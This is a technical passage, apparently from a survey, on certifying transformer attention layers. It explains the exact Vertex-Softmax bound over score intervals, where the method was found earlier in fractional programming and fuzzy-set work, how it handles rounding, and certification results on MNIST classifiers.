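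Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, make a similar argument about whole networks. A certificate depends on the relaxation's gap at the input where the margin is smallest, but researchers mostly judge relaxations by their average gap over a region. The relaxation with the smallest average gap doesn't necessarily certify the most inputs.

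### An example with three keys

Let K = 3, let every score lie in [−1, 1] and let c = (1, 2, 4). The constant bounds are then the same for every weight:

smallest: e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 2e) ≈ 0.368 / 5.804 ≈ 0.063

largest: e / (e + 2e⁻¹) ≈ 2.718 / 3.454 ≈ 0.787

All three coefficients are positive, so the sign rule gives the lower end of each interval. The bound is (1 + 2 + 4) × 0.0634 ≈ 0.444.

This bound is sound, but the objective is a weighted average of 1, 2 and 4, so it cannot fall below 1. Ignoring the scores and using the smallest coefficient would have given a tighter bound. The three lower ends add up to only 0.19, so the calculation leaves 81% of the attention unassigned and adds nothing for it to the sum.

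Requiring the weights to sum to one turns the calculation into a small linear program, which a greedy method solves. The method starts every weight at its lower end, then gives the remaining 0.810 to the keys with the smallest coefficients first. Key 1 receives 0.724, which brings it to its upper end, and key 2 receives the last 0.086. The weights are then about (0.787, 0.150, 0.063), and the bound is 0.787 + 0.299 + 0.254 = 1.340.

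*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) uses a program of this kind as a fast certificate for one attention head, with an additional limit on how far the weights can move in total. That limit does not affect the result in this example. The greedy method is fast enough for very long inputs. With the intervals already known, Ataei used it to solve the program for a million keys in 1.4 seconds.

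Comparing four corners of the box gives an exact minimum of 1.426. The weights that give 1.340 can't occur together, because the first weight reaches 0.787 only if s_2 = −1 and the third falls to 0.063 only if s_2 = 1. When the first weight is at its maximum, the other two are both about 0.1065, and the objective is 0.787 + 6 × 0.1065 ≈ 1.426.

The conflict also shows in the ratio of two weights, which equals exp(s_i − s_j) and so cannot exceed e² ≈ 7.4 in this box. Two of the weights that give 1.340 are 0.787 and 0.063, a ratio of about 12.4. Requiring a_i ≤ exp(u_i − ℓ_j) a_j for each pair of keys would remove the remaining slack, because these limits and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 describe exactly the weights that scores in the box can produce.

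### Adding a constant to the coefficients

If a verifier adds the same number d to every coefficient, the objective rises by d for every score vector, because the weights sum to one. The exact minimum and the bound that enforces this sum constraint therefore also rise by d, but the bound from separate intervals does not. For c = (101, 102, 104), the exact minimum is 101.426, but separate intervals give a bound of 307 × 0.0634 ≈ 19.5.

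A verifier can exploit this defect by subtracting a constant from the coefficients, computing the bound and adding the constant back. Subtracting 1 leaves (0, 1, 3), for which separate intervals give 0.254, or 1.254 after adding the 1 back. The best constant here is 2, which leaves (−1, 0, 2) and gives a bound of 2 − 0.787 + 2 × 0.0634 ≈ 1.340, the same as with the sum-to-one constraint. By linear programming duality, separate intervals with the best constant always give the same bound as the linear program with the constraint.

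The shift helps because a coefficient's sign does not reliably indicate whether the worst case raises or lowers the corresponding score. As Ataei notes, the derivative of the objective with respect to s_j is a_j(c_j − c · a). Raising a key's score therefore lowers the objective exactly when its coefficient is below the current weighted average. In the example, the worst case raises the first score and lowers the other two, although all three coefficients are positive.

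Curved relaxations are also sensitive to the shift. The plain LSE lower bound of Wei and colleagues equals the true weight at every corner of the score box, including (1, −1, −1), where the objective is smallest. But for c = (1, 2, 4), the weighted sum of these bounds has a minimum of 1.244, which is lower than the 1.340 obtained from constant bounds with the sum enforced. This minimum lies inside the box, near (0.38, −0.31, −1), where the true objective is 1.716 and the three lower bounds add up to only 0.725. A relaxation can therefore be exact at the score vector that minimises the objective and still leave slack, because the relaxation may reach its minimum elsewhere.

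| Bound on the example | Coefficients (1, 2, 4) | Coefficients (0, 1, 3), then add 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.444 | 1.254 |
| Plain LSE lower bounds | 1.244 | 1.420 |
| Intervals that sum to one | 1.340 | 1.340 |
| Exact minimum | 1.426 | 1.426 |

Subtracting the smallest coefficient brings the LSE bound within 0.006 of the exact minimum. In this example, most of the slack came from how the verifier combined the bounds, and only a little from the curves. More slack may remain in other examples.

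None of these bounds can exceed 1.426. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi observe that a sound bound computed only from c and the score intervals must hold at every point of the box, including where the objective is smallest. A higher bound requires information that the score box does not contain.

### Dependence on the input

A score box records the range of each score but not how the scores vary together. CROWN uses this missing information because its backward pass carries its affine bounds on the weights back to the input, where contributions from a shared input can cancel.

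Two keys are enough to show the effect. Let x_1 and x_2 each lie in [−1, 1], and let

s_1 = x_1 and s_2 = t x_1 + (1 − t) x_2,

where t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the second score that comes from the same input as the first. Both scores range over [−1, 1] whatever t is, so the score box never changes. Let the objective be the first weight alone, c = (1, 0). Its exact minimum over the box is 0.119 for every t.

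For the affine relaxation, take the tangent to the two-key LSE lower bound at the centre of the box:

a_1 ≥ 0.324 − 0.162(s_2 − s_1).

This plane uses the same score intervals and ignores the objective. But s_2 − s_1 = (1 − t)(x_2 − x_1), which is at most 2(1 − t), so after substitution the bound is 0.324t. A verifier can also tune the relaxation by moving the tangent point. Any tangent point gives a sound bound, and the best one here is at the largest difference the inputs allow.

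| Shared part t | Tangent at the centre | Tuned tangent | Exact over the box | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.182 |
| 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.197 | 0.119 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.119 | 0.500 |

With independent scores (t = 0), the exact box solution is the true answer, and the tangent at the centre certifies nothing. Once t exceeds about 0.37, the centre tangent gives a better bound than the exact box solution. The tuned tangent is at least as good as the exact box solution at every t, but only because this objective contains a single weight. In the three-key example with c = (1, 2, 4) and independent scores, no choice of tangents to the plain LSE bounds can give a bound above 1.244.

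We therefore distinguish two kinds of slack. Softmax slack is the exact minimum over the score box minus the relaxation's minimum over the same box. Certificate slack is the true minimum over all allowed inputs minus the verifier's final bound. At t = 0.5, the tangent at the centre is looser at the softmax than the exact box solution but gives a tighter certificate. Its softmax slack is 0.119, compared with zero for the exact box solution, and its certificate slack is 0.107, compared with 0.150.

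A verifier can recover some of the lost dependence by bounding score differences directly, as *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does with polynomial zonotopes. At t = 1, the difference is always zero, so its interval is enough to prove that the weight is exactly 0.5. However, these intervals still do not capture how the scores vary with the values that the weights multiply.

### The trade on a trained model

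Ataei compared the two approaches on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. Each test let the tokens that one head reads move within balls, with radii proportional to the length of each token's vector, and bounded the head's output in one direction. CROWN and α-CROWN used the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. The interval certificate was the linear program with the sum-to-one constraint, with every value at its most extreme. The table gives the median gap between the certified bound and the worst case, as a percentage of the range over which the output can move:

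| Query token | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Interval certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 19.3% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 21.5% |
| Perturbed | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| Perturbed | 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 23.3% |
| Perturbed | 1% | 217% | 172% | 26.9% |

For a fixed query, Ataei measured the gap against the exact worst case. For a perturbed query, Ataei used the worst case found by a search, so the true gaps may be somewhat smaller.

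CROWN's large advantage at small radii disappears as the radius grows. Over a small enough region, attention is close to a linear function of the input, so a linear relaxation can approximate it closely. CROWN's gap grew roughly with the square of the radius when the query was fixed, and slightly faster when the query varied. The interval certificate loses the link between scores and values at any radius, and its gap grew roughly in proportion to the radius. The output's range also grows in proportion to the radius, so the percentages in the last column change little.

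The comparison is indirect because the interval certificate does not solve the softmax problem exactly. An exact solution over the score box would give somewhat tighter bounds but would discard the same link, and Ataei constructs a two-key head on which it still leaves a gap proportional to the radius. The exact solution would therefore probably still do worse than CROWN at the smallest radii, where the interval certificate is worse by a factor of more than eight with a fixed query.

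### Tuning the relaxation to the margin

An affine relaxation can be tuned to the objective. α-CROWN does this by adjusting its slopes in every layer to tighten the final margin bound. Xu and colleagues point out that adjusting the slopes can also tighten the intervals of intermediate neurons, on which later relaxations depend. In a transformer, the same adjustment can tighten the score intervals.

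The products inside attention show why this tuning matters. Suppose that x and y both lie in [−1, 1]. Two planes bound the product xy from below:

xy ≥ −x − y − 1 and xy ≥ x + y − 1.

The two planes have the same average gap over the square. At (1, 1), where the product is 1, the first plane gives −3 and the second is exact. At (−1, −1), the first is exact and the second gives −3. The better plane therefore depends on where the worst case lies, which cannot be determined from the average gap. Huang and colleagues note that every mixture of the two planes also has the same average gap, and they tune the mixture to the property being verified. They report that their approach verified 85% of the instances that existing methods could not.

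Liu and colleagues tune the same kind of mixture against the final margin, and the improvement grows with the number of layers. On one-layer classifiers for the SST film reviews, the tuned method certified about the same radii as the fixed planes of the 2020 transformer verifier. With six layers, it certified radii up to 3.6 times as large. The tuned method did worse than the fixed planes in only one of 1,400 verification tasks across ten models.

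These gains concern the products, so they do not measure the softmax slack. Tuning also cannot remove the loss from relaxing each operation separately. Still, in one of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's own tests, on an attention block with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified more inputs than their exact softmax solver. For full blocks, they therefore run ordinary CROWN alongside the exact solver. Both methods give a sound lower bound on the margin against each rival class, so the verifier can keep the larger bound.

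## The exact minimum over a score box

In the previous section's three-key example, every method that first bounded the attention weights gave a lower bound below the true minimum of 1.426, and the loosest gave 0.444. Vertex-Softmax, the method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, avoids this slack by minimising c · softmax(s) directly over the score box. Finding the exact minimum takes little more computation than sorting K numbers.

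The minimum always occurs at a threshold vertex, a corner of the box where the keys with the smallest coefficients have their scores at the upper end of their intervals and the remaining keys have theirs at the lower end. There is one threshold vertex for each number m of keys with scores at the upper end, from 0 to K, so a verifier can evaluate all K + 1 of them and keep the smallest value.

### Softmax as a ratio of linear functions

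The proof begins with a change of variables that removes the exponentials. Let

y_j = exp(s_j), y_j⁻ = exp(ℓ_j) and y_j⁺ = exp(u_j).

The exponential is an increasing function, so s_j lies in [ℓ_j, u_j] exactly when y_j lies in [y_j⁻, y_j⁺]. Each corner of the score box corresponds to a corner of the new box. The objective becomes

R(y) = Σ_j c_j y_j / Σ_j y_j,

which is a weighted average of the coefficients with the y_j as weights. Both the numerator and the denominator are linear in y, and the denominator is always positive. Minimising such a ratio under linear constraints is called linear-fractional programming, and researchers had studied it for decades before anyone tried to verify a transformer.

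### Why some corner is optimal

Fix every variable except y_i, and write A = Σ_{j≠i} c_j y_j and D = Σ_{j≠i} y_j for the contributions of the other keys. Then

R = (c_i y_i + A) / (y_i + D), and its derivative in y_i is (c_i D − A) / (y_i + D)².

The numerator of the derivative does not contain y_i, so its sign is the same over the whole interval. R therefore only rises, only falls or stays constant as y_i moves from one end to the other, so it reaches its minimum over the interval at one of the two ends.

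R attains its minimum somewhere in the box because R is continuous and the box is closed and bounded. From any such minimum point, we can reach a corner by moving each of the K variables in turn to whichever end of its interval gives the lower R. No move can raise R, and R is already at its minimum, so the corner has the same value.

This argument proves that an optimal corner exists but does not identify it, because the better endpoint for one key's score depends on the other keys' scores. A box with K uncertain scores has 2^K corners. A computer can quickly check all 65,536 corners for 16 keys, but not the about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ corners for 64 keys.

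### Why a threshold vertex is optimal

Let ρ be the minimum of R over the box, and let y* be a point where R equals ρ. For any y in the box,

R(y) − ρ = Σ_j (c_j − ρ) y_j / Σ_j y_j.

The left side is never negative and the denominator is positive, so the sum Σ_j (c_j − ρ) y_j is never negative anywhere in the box. At y* it is zero. Hence y* minimises this sum, which is a linear function with one separate term per key. Each variable can be chosen on its own:

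- if c_j < ρ, the term is smallest at the upper end, so y_j* = y_j⁺;
- if c_j > ρ, the term is smallest at the lower end, so y_j* = y_j⁻;
- if c_j = ρ, the term is zero whatever y_j is, so the key can go to either end.

If the tied keys, those with c_j = ρ, are set to their upper score bounds, the raised keys are exactly those with c_j ≤ ρ. These keys come first when all keys are sorted by increasing coefficient, and the resulting choice of scores is called a threshold vertex. Because ρ is not known in advance, the solver tries every possible number of raised keys.

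Ataei later restated the result for maxima, where the raised keys are those with the largest coefficients, and gave a shorter argument that works directly with the scores. For a minimum, the argument uses the derivative from the previous section, which equals a_j(c_j − ρ) at an optimal point. If c_j is below ρ, raising s_j would lower the objective, so s_j must already be at its upper end. Likewise, if c_j is above ρ, s_j must be at its lower end.

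Two of the K + 1 candidates are unnecessary when there are at least two keys. If the coefficients are not all equal, ρ lies strictly between the smallest and the largest because every key has a positive weight, so the key with the smallest coefficient is always raised and the key with the largest is always lowered. If the coefficients are all equal, every corner gives the same value.

The linear function also provides a way to check a proposed bound r without knowing which corner is optimal. Define

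h(r) = Σ_j min{(c_j − r) y_j⁻, (c_j − r) y_j⁺}.

Let h(r) be the smallest value that Σ_j (c_j − r) y_j takes over the box. If h(r) ≥ 0, then R(y) ≥ r for every y in the box, so r is a sound lower bound. If h(r) < 0, then R(y) < r for some y in the box. The function h decreases as r grows and crosses zero at the minimum of R over the box.

A threshold vertex with value τ is therefore optimal if all its raised keys have coefficients of at most τ and all its lowered keys have coefficients of at least τ. A solver can stop as soon as it finds such a vertex.

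### The algorithm

Vertex-Softmax takes c, ℓ and u and proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the keys so that c_1 ≤ c_2 ≤ … ≤ c_K.
2. Find the largest upper end, a = max_j u_j, and compute exp(ℓ_j − a) and exp(u_j − a) for each key. These take the place of y_j⁻ and y_j⁺.
3. Working from the first key to the last, accumulate the sums of y_j⁺ and of c_j y_j⁺.
4. Working from the last key to the first, accumulate the sums of y_j⁻ and of c_j y_j⁻.
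5. For each m from 0 to K, combine the sums to get the value of the threshold vertex with m raised keys:

   τ_m = (Σ_{j≤m} c_j y_j⁺ + Σ_{j>m} c_j y_j⁻) / (Σ_{j≤m} y_j⁺ + Σ_{j>m} y_j⁻).

6. Return the smallest τ_m.

Subtracting a in step 2 multiplies every y_j by the same factor, exp(−a), which cancels in the ratio. The subtraction keeps all the exponentials between 0 and 1. Without it, a score above about 88 would overflow in single precision.

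With the accumulated sums stored, each ratio takes two additions and a division, instead of about K additions from scratch. Computing the whole list then takes time proportional to K rather than K², so the sort dominates and the total time is O(K log K).

In the example with c = (1, 2, 4) and every score in [−1, 1], the coefficients are already sorted and a = 1. Each y_j⁺ is therefore exp(0) = 1 and each y_j⁻ is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135.

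| m | Scores | Numerator | Denominator | τ_m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1, −1) | 0.947 | 0.406 | 2.333 |
| 1 | (1, −1, −1) | 1.812 | 1.271 | 1.426 |
| 2 | (1, 1, −1) | 3.541 | 2.135 | 1.658 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 7.000 | 3.000 | 2.333 |

The minimum is 1.426, with only the first key raised. This vertex passes the optimality test because the raised coefficient, 1, is below 1.426 and the lowered coefficients, 2 and 4, are above it. The vertex with keys 1 and 2 raised has a value of 1.658 and fails the test. Key 2 has a coefficient of 2, which is above 1.658, so lowering its score reduces the average. The function h gives the same minimum, since h(1.42) ≈ 0.02 and h(1.43) ≈ −0.01, so 1.42 is a sound lower bound and 1.43 is not.

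The coefficients alone determine the order in which keys are raised, but the number raised at the minimum also depends on the score intervals. Suppose the first score lies in [−5, −3] and the other two stay in [−1, 1]. Raising only key 1 now gives 2.873, because that key has little weight even at its upper end. This value is above the second coefficient, so raising key 2 as well reduces it to the minimum, 2.219.

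The same procedure gives the exact maximum when run on −c. In the original example the maximum is 3.467, at scores (−1, −1, 1), so the row's contribution ranges over [1.426, 3.467].

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared their threshold solver with a program that evaluates every corner of the box. For 8, 12 and 16 keys, the results differed by at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about the size of single-precision rounding error. This comparison tests the code, since the theorem already guarantees the formula. With 16 keys, full enumeration took 0.114 seconds and the threshold solver took 0.00037, about 300 times less. Enumeration is infeasible for longer rows, but the threshold solver took 0.0016 seconds for 64 keys and 0.0045 for 128, and it remained practical at 512.

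### The limit on bounds from score intervals

The exact minimum is the best lower bound obtainable from score intervals. A sound bound computed only from c, ℓ and u must hold at the point of the box where the objective is smallest, so it cannot exceed the exact minimum.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state this as a corollary and stress that it holds for every choice of c, ℓ and u separately. A relaxation restricted to this information therefore cannot return a higher bound than Vertex-Softmax on any row, no matter how much computation its designers use to tune it. Vertex-Softmax returns its bound after a single sort.

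The proof of the corollary doesn't use the threshold theorem and would hold for any exact solver, including one that checks all 2^K corners. The threshold theorem lets a solver reach the limit with little computation.

The result also applies when a verifier knows only an interval for what each key's value contributes to the margin and an interval for each score, and must allow every combination. Since the attention weights are never negative, the worst combination has every contribution at its lower end. The exact minimum computed with these lower ends as fixed coefficients is therefore still the best possible bound.

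The corollary does not cover a verifier that uses more information than the score intervals. If all three scores in the example equal the same input, which ranges over [−1, 1], the objective is always 2.333. The score intervals are unchanged, so Vertex-Softmax still returns 1.426, the value at scores (1, −1, −1), which the network cannot produce. A method that tracks the shared input can prove a higher bound without contradicting the corollary, as the tangent planes of the previous section did.

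The corollary also does not apply to the margin of a whole network. Vertex-Softmax is exact only for one row, after the verifier has fixed the coefficients and intervals. A verifier adds up the minima of many rows and heads, and each minimum may require a different input. The linear lower bound that supplied the coefficients is usually a relaxation too.

### Rounding errors

The theorems assume exact real arithmetic, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ran their experiments in PyTorch with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation.

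Rounding errors matter more for an exact solver than for a relaxation. A relaxation usually lies some distance below the true minimum, so its bound can remain sound despite a small upward error. Vertex-Softmax computes the minimum itself, so any upward error makes its bound too high and, strictly speaking, unsound. A search that misses the smallest candidate τ_m also makes the bound too high, because every candidate is a value that the objective attains in the box.

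Very wide intervals can also cause underflow. Subtracting the largest upper end from every score prevents overflow, but single precision rounds the exponential of any score more than about 104 below it to zero. If every term in a candidate rounds to zero, the ratio becomes zero divided by zero, and the code must handle that case separately.

For a bound that remains valid under rounding, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe a version based on interval arithmetic with outward rounding. It replaces every number by a small interval that is sure to contain the exact value:

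1. Enclose each exp(ℓ_j − a) and exp(u_j − a) in an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up.
2. For each m, add up these intervals to enclose the numerator and the denominator of τ_m.
3. Divide one enclosure by the other. The denominator is positive, so the result is a finite interval that contains τ_m.
4. Return the smallest of the lower ends.

The returned number can be slightly below the exact minimum but never above it. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi implemented this version in high-precision decimal arithmetic. They found no violation when they checked it on 360 random score boxes with up to eight keys and on one more box with very large differences between scores.

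Alternatively, a verifier can subtract a small tolerance from the floating-point answer and evaluate h at the result with outward rounding. If the computed lower limit on h is not negative, the bound is proved, even if the sort or the search was incorrect.

Either method guards against rounding error only in the softmax step. The numbers c, ℓ and u come from the rest of the verifier, which also rounds, so an interval [ℓ_j, u_j] may already be slightly too narrow when it reaches the solver. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore also looked for certificates that could plausibly have depended on rounding. On 500 Fashion-MNIST clothing images, at a radius of 0.02, none of the certified margins was between 0 and 0.0001, so ordinary rounding errors are unlikely to have changed any of those verdicts. This check is not a proof for the whole network, and it would offer no protection against a network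 designed to exploit rounding.

### Earlier solutions of the same problem

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe the corner property as classical, citing Werner Dinkelbach's 1967 paper on fractional programming. They present the reduction to K + 1 threshold vertices as their own contribution, but it is also much older than transformers. Researchers in at least two other fields had already found it under different names.

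The earliest clear match is *An Explicit General Solution in Linear Fractional Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1971), which maximises a ratio of two linear functions whose variables, after a linear transformation, each lie in an interval. If the transformation is the identity and every coefficient in the denominator is 1, this is the score-box problem, stated as a maximisation. Their solution sorts the coefficients, then moves one variable at a time to the other end of its interval, recomputing the ratio after each move. It stops when the ratio is at least as large as the next coefficient. Each ratio it computes is the value at a threshold vertex.

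In the three-key example, the minimisation version starts with every score at its lower end, where the average is 2.333. Raising key 1's score lowers the average to 1.426. The next coefficient is 2, which is higher than 1.426, so the search stops after one step. Charnes and Cooper used linear programming duality to prove that the stopping rule is correct. When the rule applies, they construct a dual solution with the same value as the current solution, so neither can be improved.

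In the same year, Robillard (1971), in *(0, 1) hyperbolic programming problems*, gave an algorithm for ratios in which every variable is either 0 or 1, and it too needs only one scan of the fractions involved. The softmax problem takes this form once the corner property has reduced it to choosing one end of each key's score interval. *Hyperbolic 0-1 Programming and Query Optimization in Information Retrieval* (1990) later showed that the problem can be solved in linear time if the denominator is always positive. Without that condition, the problem is NP-hard, and so is finding an answer within any fixed factor of the best one. Exponentials are always positive, so the score-box problem can be solved in linear time.

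The second field is decision analysis, where the problem is known as the fuzzy weighted average. Suppose a committee rates a project on several criteria, and the ratings and the importance of each criterion are vague. Fuzzy arithmetic represents each vague quantity as a nested family of intervals. At each level, the analyst needs the smallest and largest weighted average that the intervals allow.

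van den Broek and Noppen (2009), in *Fuzzy Weighted Average*, trace the corner property in this setting to work published in 1987 and 1992. For the minimum, every rating is at its lower end, and every weight is at one end or the other. The replacement of value contributions by their lower ends in transformer verification is the same step. Van den Broek and Noppen then sort the ratings and raise the weights one by one until the average no longer exceeds the next rating. They note that Chiao had already solved the problem in 2000 by computing all the candidate ratios and taking the smallest, which is how Vertex-Softmax does it.

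Their worked example can be read as an attention row with the same numbers. It has six ratings whose lower ends are 1 to 6, and each weight lies between 1 and 3. In the attention row, c = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) and every score lies in [0, log 3]. The threshold vertices with one to five raised keys have the values 23/8, 27/10, 33/12, 41/14 and 51/16. The smallest is 27/10 = 2.7, with two raised keys, and Vertex-Softmax returns the same number.

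The formula for τ_m also gives, with the symbols renamed, the lower end of the centroid of an interval type-2 fuzzy set. An ordinary fuzzy set gives each point a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and its centroid is the average of the points weighted by those degrees. An interval type-2 fuzzy set gives only a range for each degree, so its centroid is also a range. Karnik and Mendel (2001), in *Centroid of a type-2 fuzzy set*, introduced this centroid and a procedure for computing it exactly. Mendel and Wu, in *Centroid Uncertainty Bounds for Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Sets*, credit that work with the formula for the lower end, which is the smallest of N + 1 ratios for a set with N points. Each ratio uses the upper degrees up to a "switch point" and the lower degrees after it.

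| Attention row | Fuzzy weighted average | Type-2 fuzzy set |
|---|---|---|
| coefficient c_j | lower end of a rating | position of a point |
| range of exp(s_j) | range of a weight | range of a membership degree |
| c · softmax(s) | weighted average | centroid |
| number m of raised keys | number of raised weights | switch point |

Step 2 of the algorithm already scales the exponentials to lie between 0 and 1, as membership degrees must. Existing software for type-2 fuzzy sets could therefore solve an attention row without modification. *Aggregation Using the Fuzzy Weighted Average as Computed by the Karnik–Mendel Algorithms* (Liu and Mendel, 2008) connected the two fuzzy problems long before attention layers existed.

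The Karnik–Mendel algorithm usually finds the switch point without computing every ratio. It starts from a weighted average, raises every weight whose coefficient is below that average, lowers the others and recomputes the average. It repeats these steps until the set of raised weights stops changing. In the three-key example, equal scores give an average of 2.333. The coefficients of keys 1 and 2 are below this, and raising both weights gives 1.658. Only key 1's coefficient is below 1.658, and raising its weight alone gives 1.426. The next round selects the same key, so the algorithm stops. *Revisiting Karnik–Mendel Algorithms in the framework of Linear Fractional Programming* (2017) showed that this procedure is equivalent to an efficient implementation of Dinkelbach's method, which also solves the attention problem when the query is fixed and the keys vary. The paper that Rezazadeh and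 Gholami Davoodi cite for the corner property is therefore also closely related to an algorithm for finding the threshold.

Sorting isn't necessary either. Liou and Guu (2002), in *Linear-time algorithm for the fuzzy weighted average method*, trace improvements from exponential time through O(n²) and O(n log n) to their own O(n) method. One way to reach linear time is to evaluate h at the median coefficient. If h is not negative there, the minimum is at least the median, and every key up to the median takes the upper end of its interval. If h is negative, every key from the median upwards takes the lower end. Either result settles half of the keys, whose contributions can be summed into two totals, and the search continues with the other half. The total work is proportional to K + K/2 + K/4 + …, which is less than 2K.

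The threshold theorem and the sorting algorithm are therefore rediscoveries, but their use in verification is new. Earlier softmax verifiers relaxed the weights and applied the coefficients afterwards, although other fields already had a fast, exact solution to the combined problem. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi recognised that the combined problem is tractable, identified its solution as the limit of what can be proved from score intervals, and built it into a CROWN-style verifier. The older proofs independently confirm that the softmax step is correct.

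## What the exact solution adds to robustness certificates

To certify anything about a network, a verifier must combine the exact minimum for one attention row with bounds on the rest of the network. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built their solver into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN and tested it on synthetic attention problems and small trained image classifiers. It certified more images than plain CROWN on every trained model, in one case nearly four times as many. The gains over stronger verifiers were smaller and less consistent, and most inputs remained uncertified on the models closest to a real transformer.

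### From row minima to a margin bound

For each rival class, Vertex-CROWN reduces the margin to separate row problems as the first section described, with CROWN supplying the score intervals. It also computes b′, a lower bound on the terms that contain no attention weights, β + Σ_i γ_i · (H_i + b_O). It then solves each row exactly and adds up the results to get a lower bound on the margin:

L = b′ + Σ_heads Σ_rows min c · softmax(s).

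For example, suppose one head has two rows: the three-key row whose minimum was 1.426 and the variant whose minimum was 2.219. If b′ = −3.4, the margin is at least −3.4 + 1.426 + 2.219 = 0.245, which rules out this rival class.

The bound is sound only because attention weights are never negative. Suppose a key contributes 3 but the verifier has proved only that it contributes at least 2. With a weight of 0.4, using 2 lowers the term from 1.2 to 0.8, which is safe. A weight of −0.1 would instead raise the term from −0.3 to −0.2, and the bound could end up too high.

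Computing b′ separately can loosen the bound when the network has a residual connection, which adds each token's old state to the attention output. The verifier minimises the old state and the attention output separately, so it can miss cancellation between them. Suppose an input x in [−1, 1] adds x to the margin through the old state and −x through the attention layer. The two terms always sum to 0, but their separate minima sum to −2. CROWN carries both terms back to the input together, so it can preserve such cancellations.

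On full transformer blocks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore use a hybrid that keeps the larger of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each rival class. The hybrid can certify an input that neither method certifies alone. For example, if CROWN gives 0.3 against rival A and −0.2 against rival B, while Vertex-CROWN gives −0.1 and 0.4, each method fails on one rival. The hybrid keeps 0.3 and 0.4, which are both positive, so it certifies the input.

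### Synthetic attention problems

The first experiment compares softmax bounds on randomly generated attention problems, with no trained network. For each row length from 4 to 128 keys, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi ran 600 trials at a radius of 0.02 and counted every trial in the certified rate. The baseline was the LSE bounds of Wei and colleagues. In each trial, an attack also searched for the smallest margin it could reach. The last column shows the average margin the attack reached, calculated by adding the reported gap to the certified bound.

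| Keys | Certified, LSE | Certified, exact | Mean bound, LSE | Mean bound, exact | Mean margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | −0.270 | −0.202 | 0.254 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | −0.428 | −0.337 | 0.161 |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.7% | −0.539 | −0.428 | 0.093 |
| 32 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.587 | −0.466 | 0.066 |
| 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.639 | −0.509 | 0.031 |
| 128 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.667 | −0.532 | 0.011 |

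No sound bound computed from the same score intervals can be tighter than the exact solver's, so the experiment measures how much the exact solver improves on the LSE bound. Solving softmax exactly removed 13% of the gap between the LSE bound and the attack's result at 4 keys, and 20% at 128. The true minimum may be lower than the attack's result, so the exact solver removed at least these shares of the real slack. Part of the improvement may come from how the baseline combines its bounds, since subtracting a constant from the coefficients can tighten LSE bounds considerably.

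Even so, at least 80% of the gap remained, and almost nothing was certified with 16 or more keys. The score intervals came from the interval-product rule, so they were probably much wider than necessary. The task also gets harder as rows get longer. At 128 keys the attack reduced the average margin to 0.011, which leaves little room for any certificate.

The comparison includes a reimplementation of GaLileo for rows of up to 16 keys. Its bounds were closer to the exact solution than the LSE bounds. It certified 16.5% of trials at 4 keys, with a mean bound of −0.216, and 3.7% at 8 keys, with a mean bound of −0.362. These figures need caution because GaLileo's published formulas are not always sound.

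The exact solver was also faster. At 128 keys it took 0.08 seconds, compared with 2.0 for the LSE bounds. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report a speed-up of 3 to 24 times, although it was only 2.2 times at 8 keys in their own timings. At 16 keys the exact solver took 0.03 seconds and the GaLileo reimplementation took 19, but a reimplementation's timing is weak evidence of how fast the original code runs.

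### Handwritten digits

The largest gains are on three classifiers trained on MNIST digits. Each splits the image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and applies one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. Because no nonlinear layers follow attention, softmax accounts for an unusually large part of the verification problem. Two of the classifiers distinguish only zeros from ones, and the third classifies all ten digits.

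The certified rates in this table are percentages of correctly classified images. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained each 16-token model from three random starting points, called seeds, and the 49-token model from two, then averaged the results for each model. They verified up to 1,000 images per seed for the first model and up to 500 for the others.

| Model | Radius | Certified, CROWN | Certified, Vertex-CROWN | Mean bound, CROWN | Mean bound, Vertex-CROWN |
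|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% | −8.3 | 2.4 |
| Two classes, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% | −74.5 | −2.1 |
| Two classes, 49 tokens | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Two classes, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% | −3.4 | 4.9 |
| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% | −8.9 | −2.9 |
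| Ten classes, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% | −30.8 | −7.4 |

At a radius of 0.03, which lets each pixel change by about 8 of its 255 brightness steps, Vertex-CROWN raised the certified rate on the two-class model by 57.5 percentage points with 16 tokens and by 46 points with 49 tokens. The gain varied a good deal between seeds, with resampled intervals of 39 to 67 points for 16 tokens and 33 to 59 points for 49 tokens. With only two or three seeds, these intervals are little more than the range from the worst seed to the best, but even the worst seed improved substantially.

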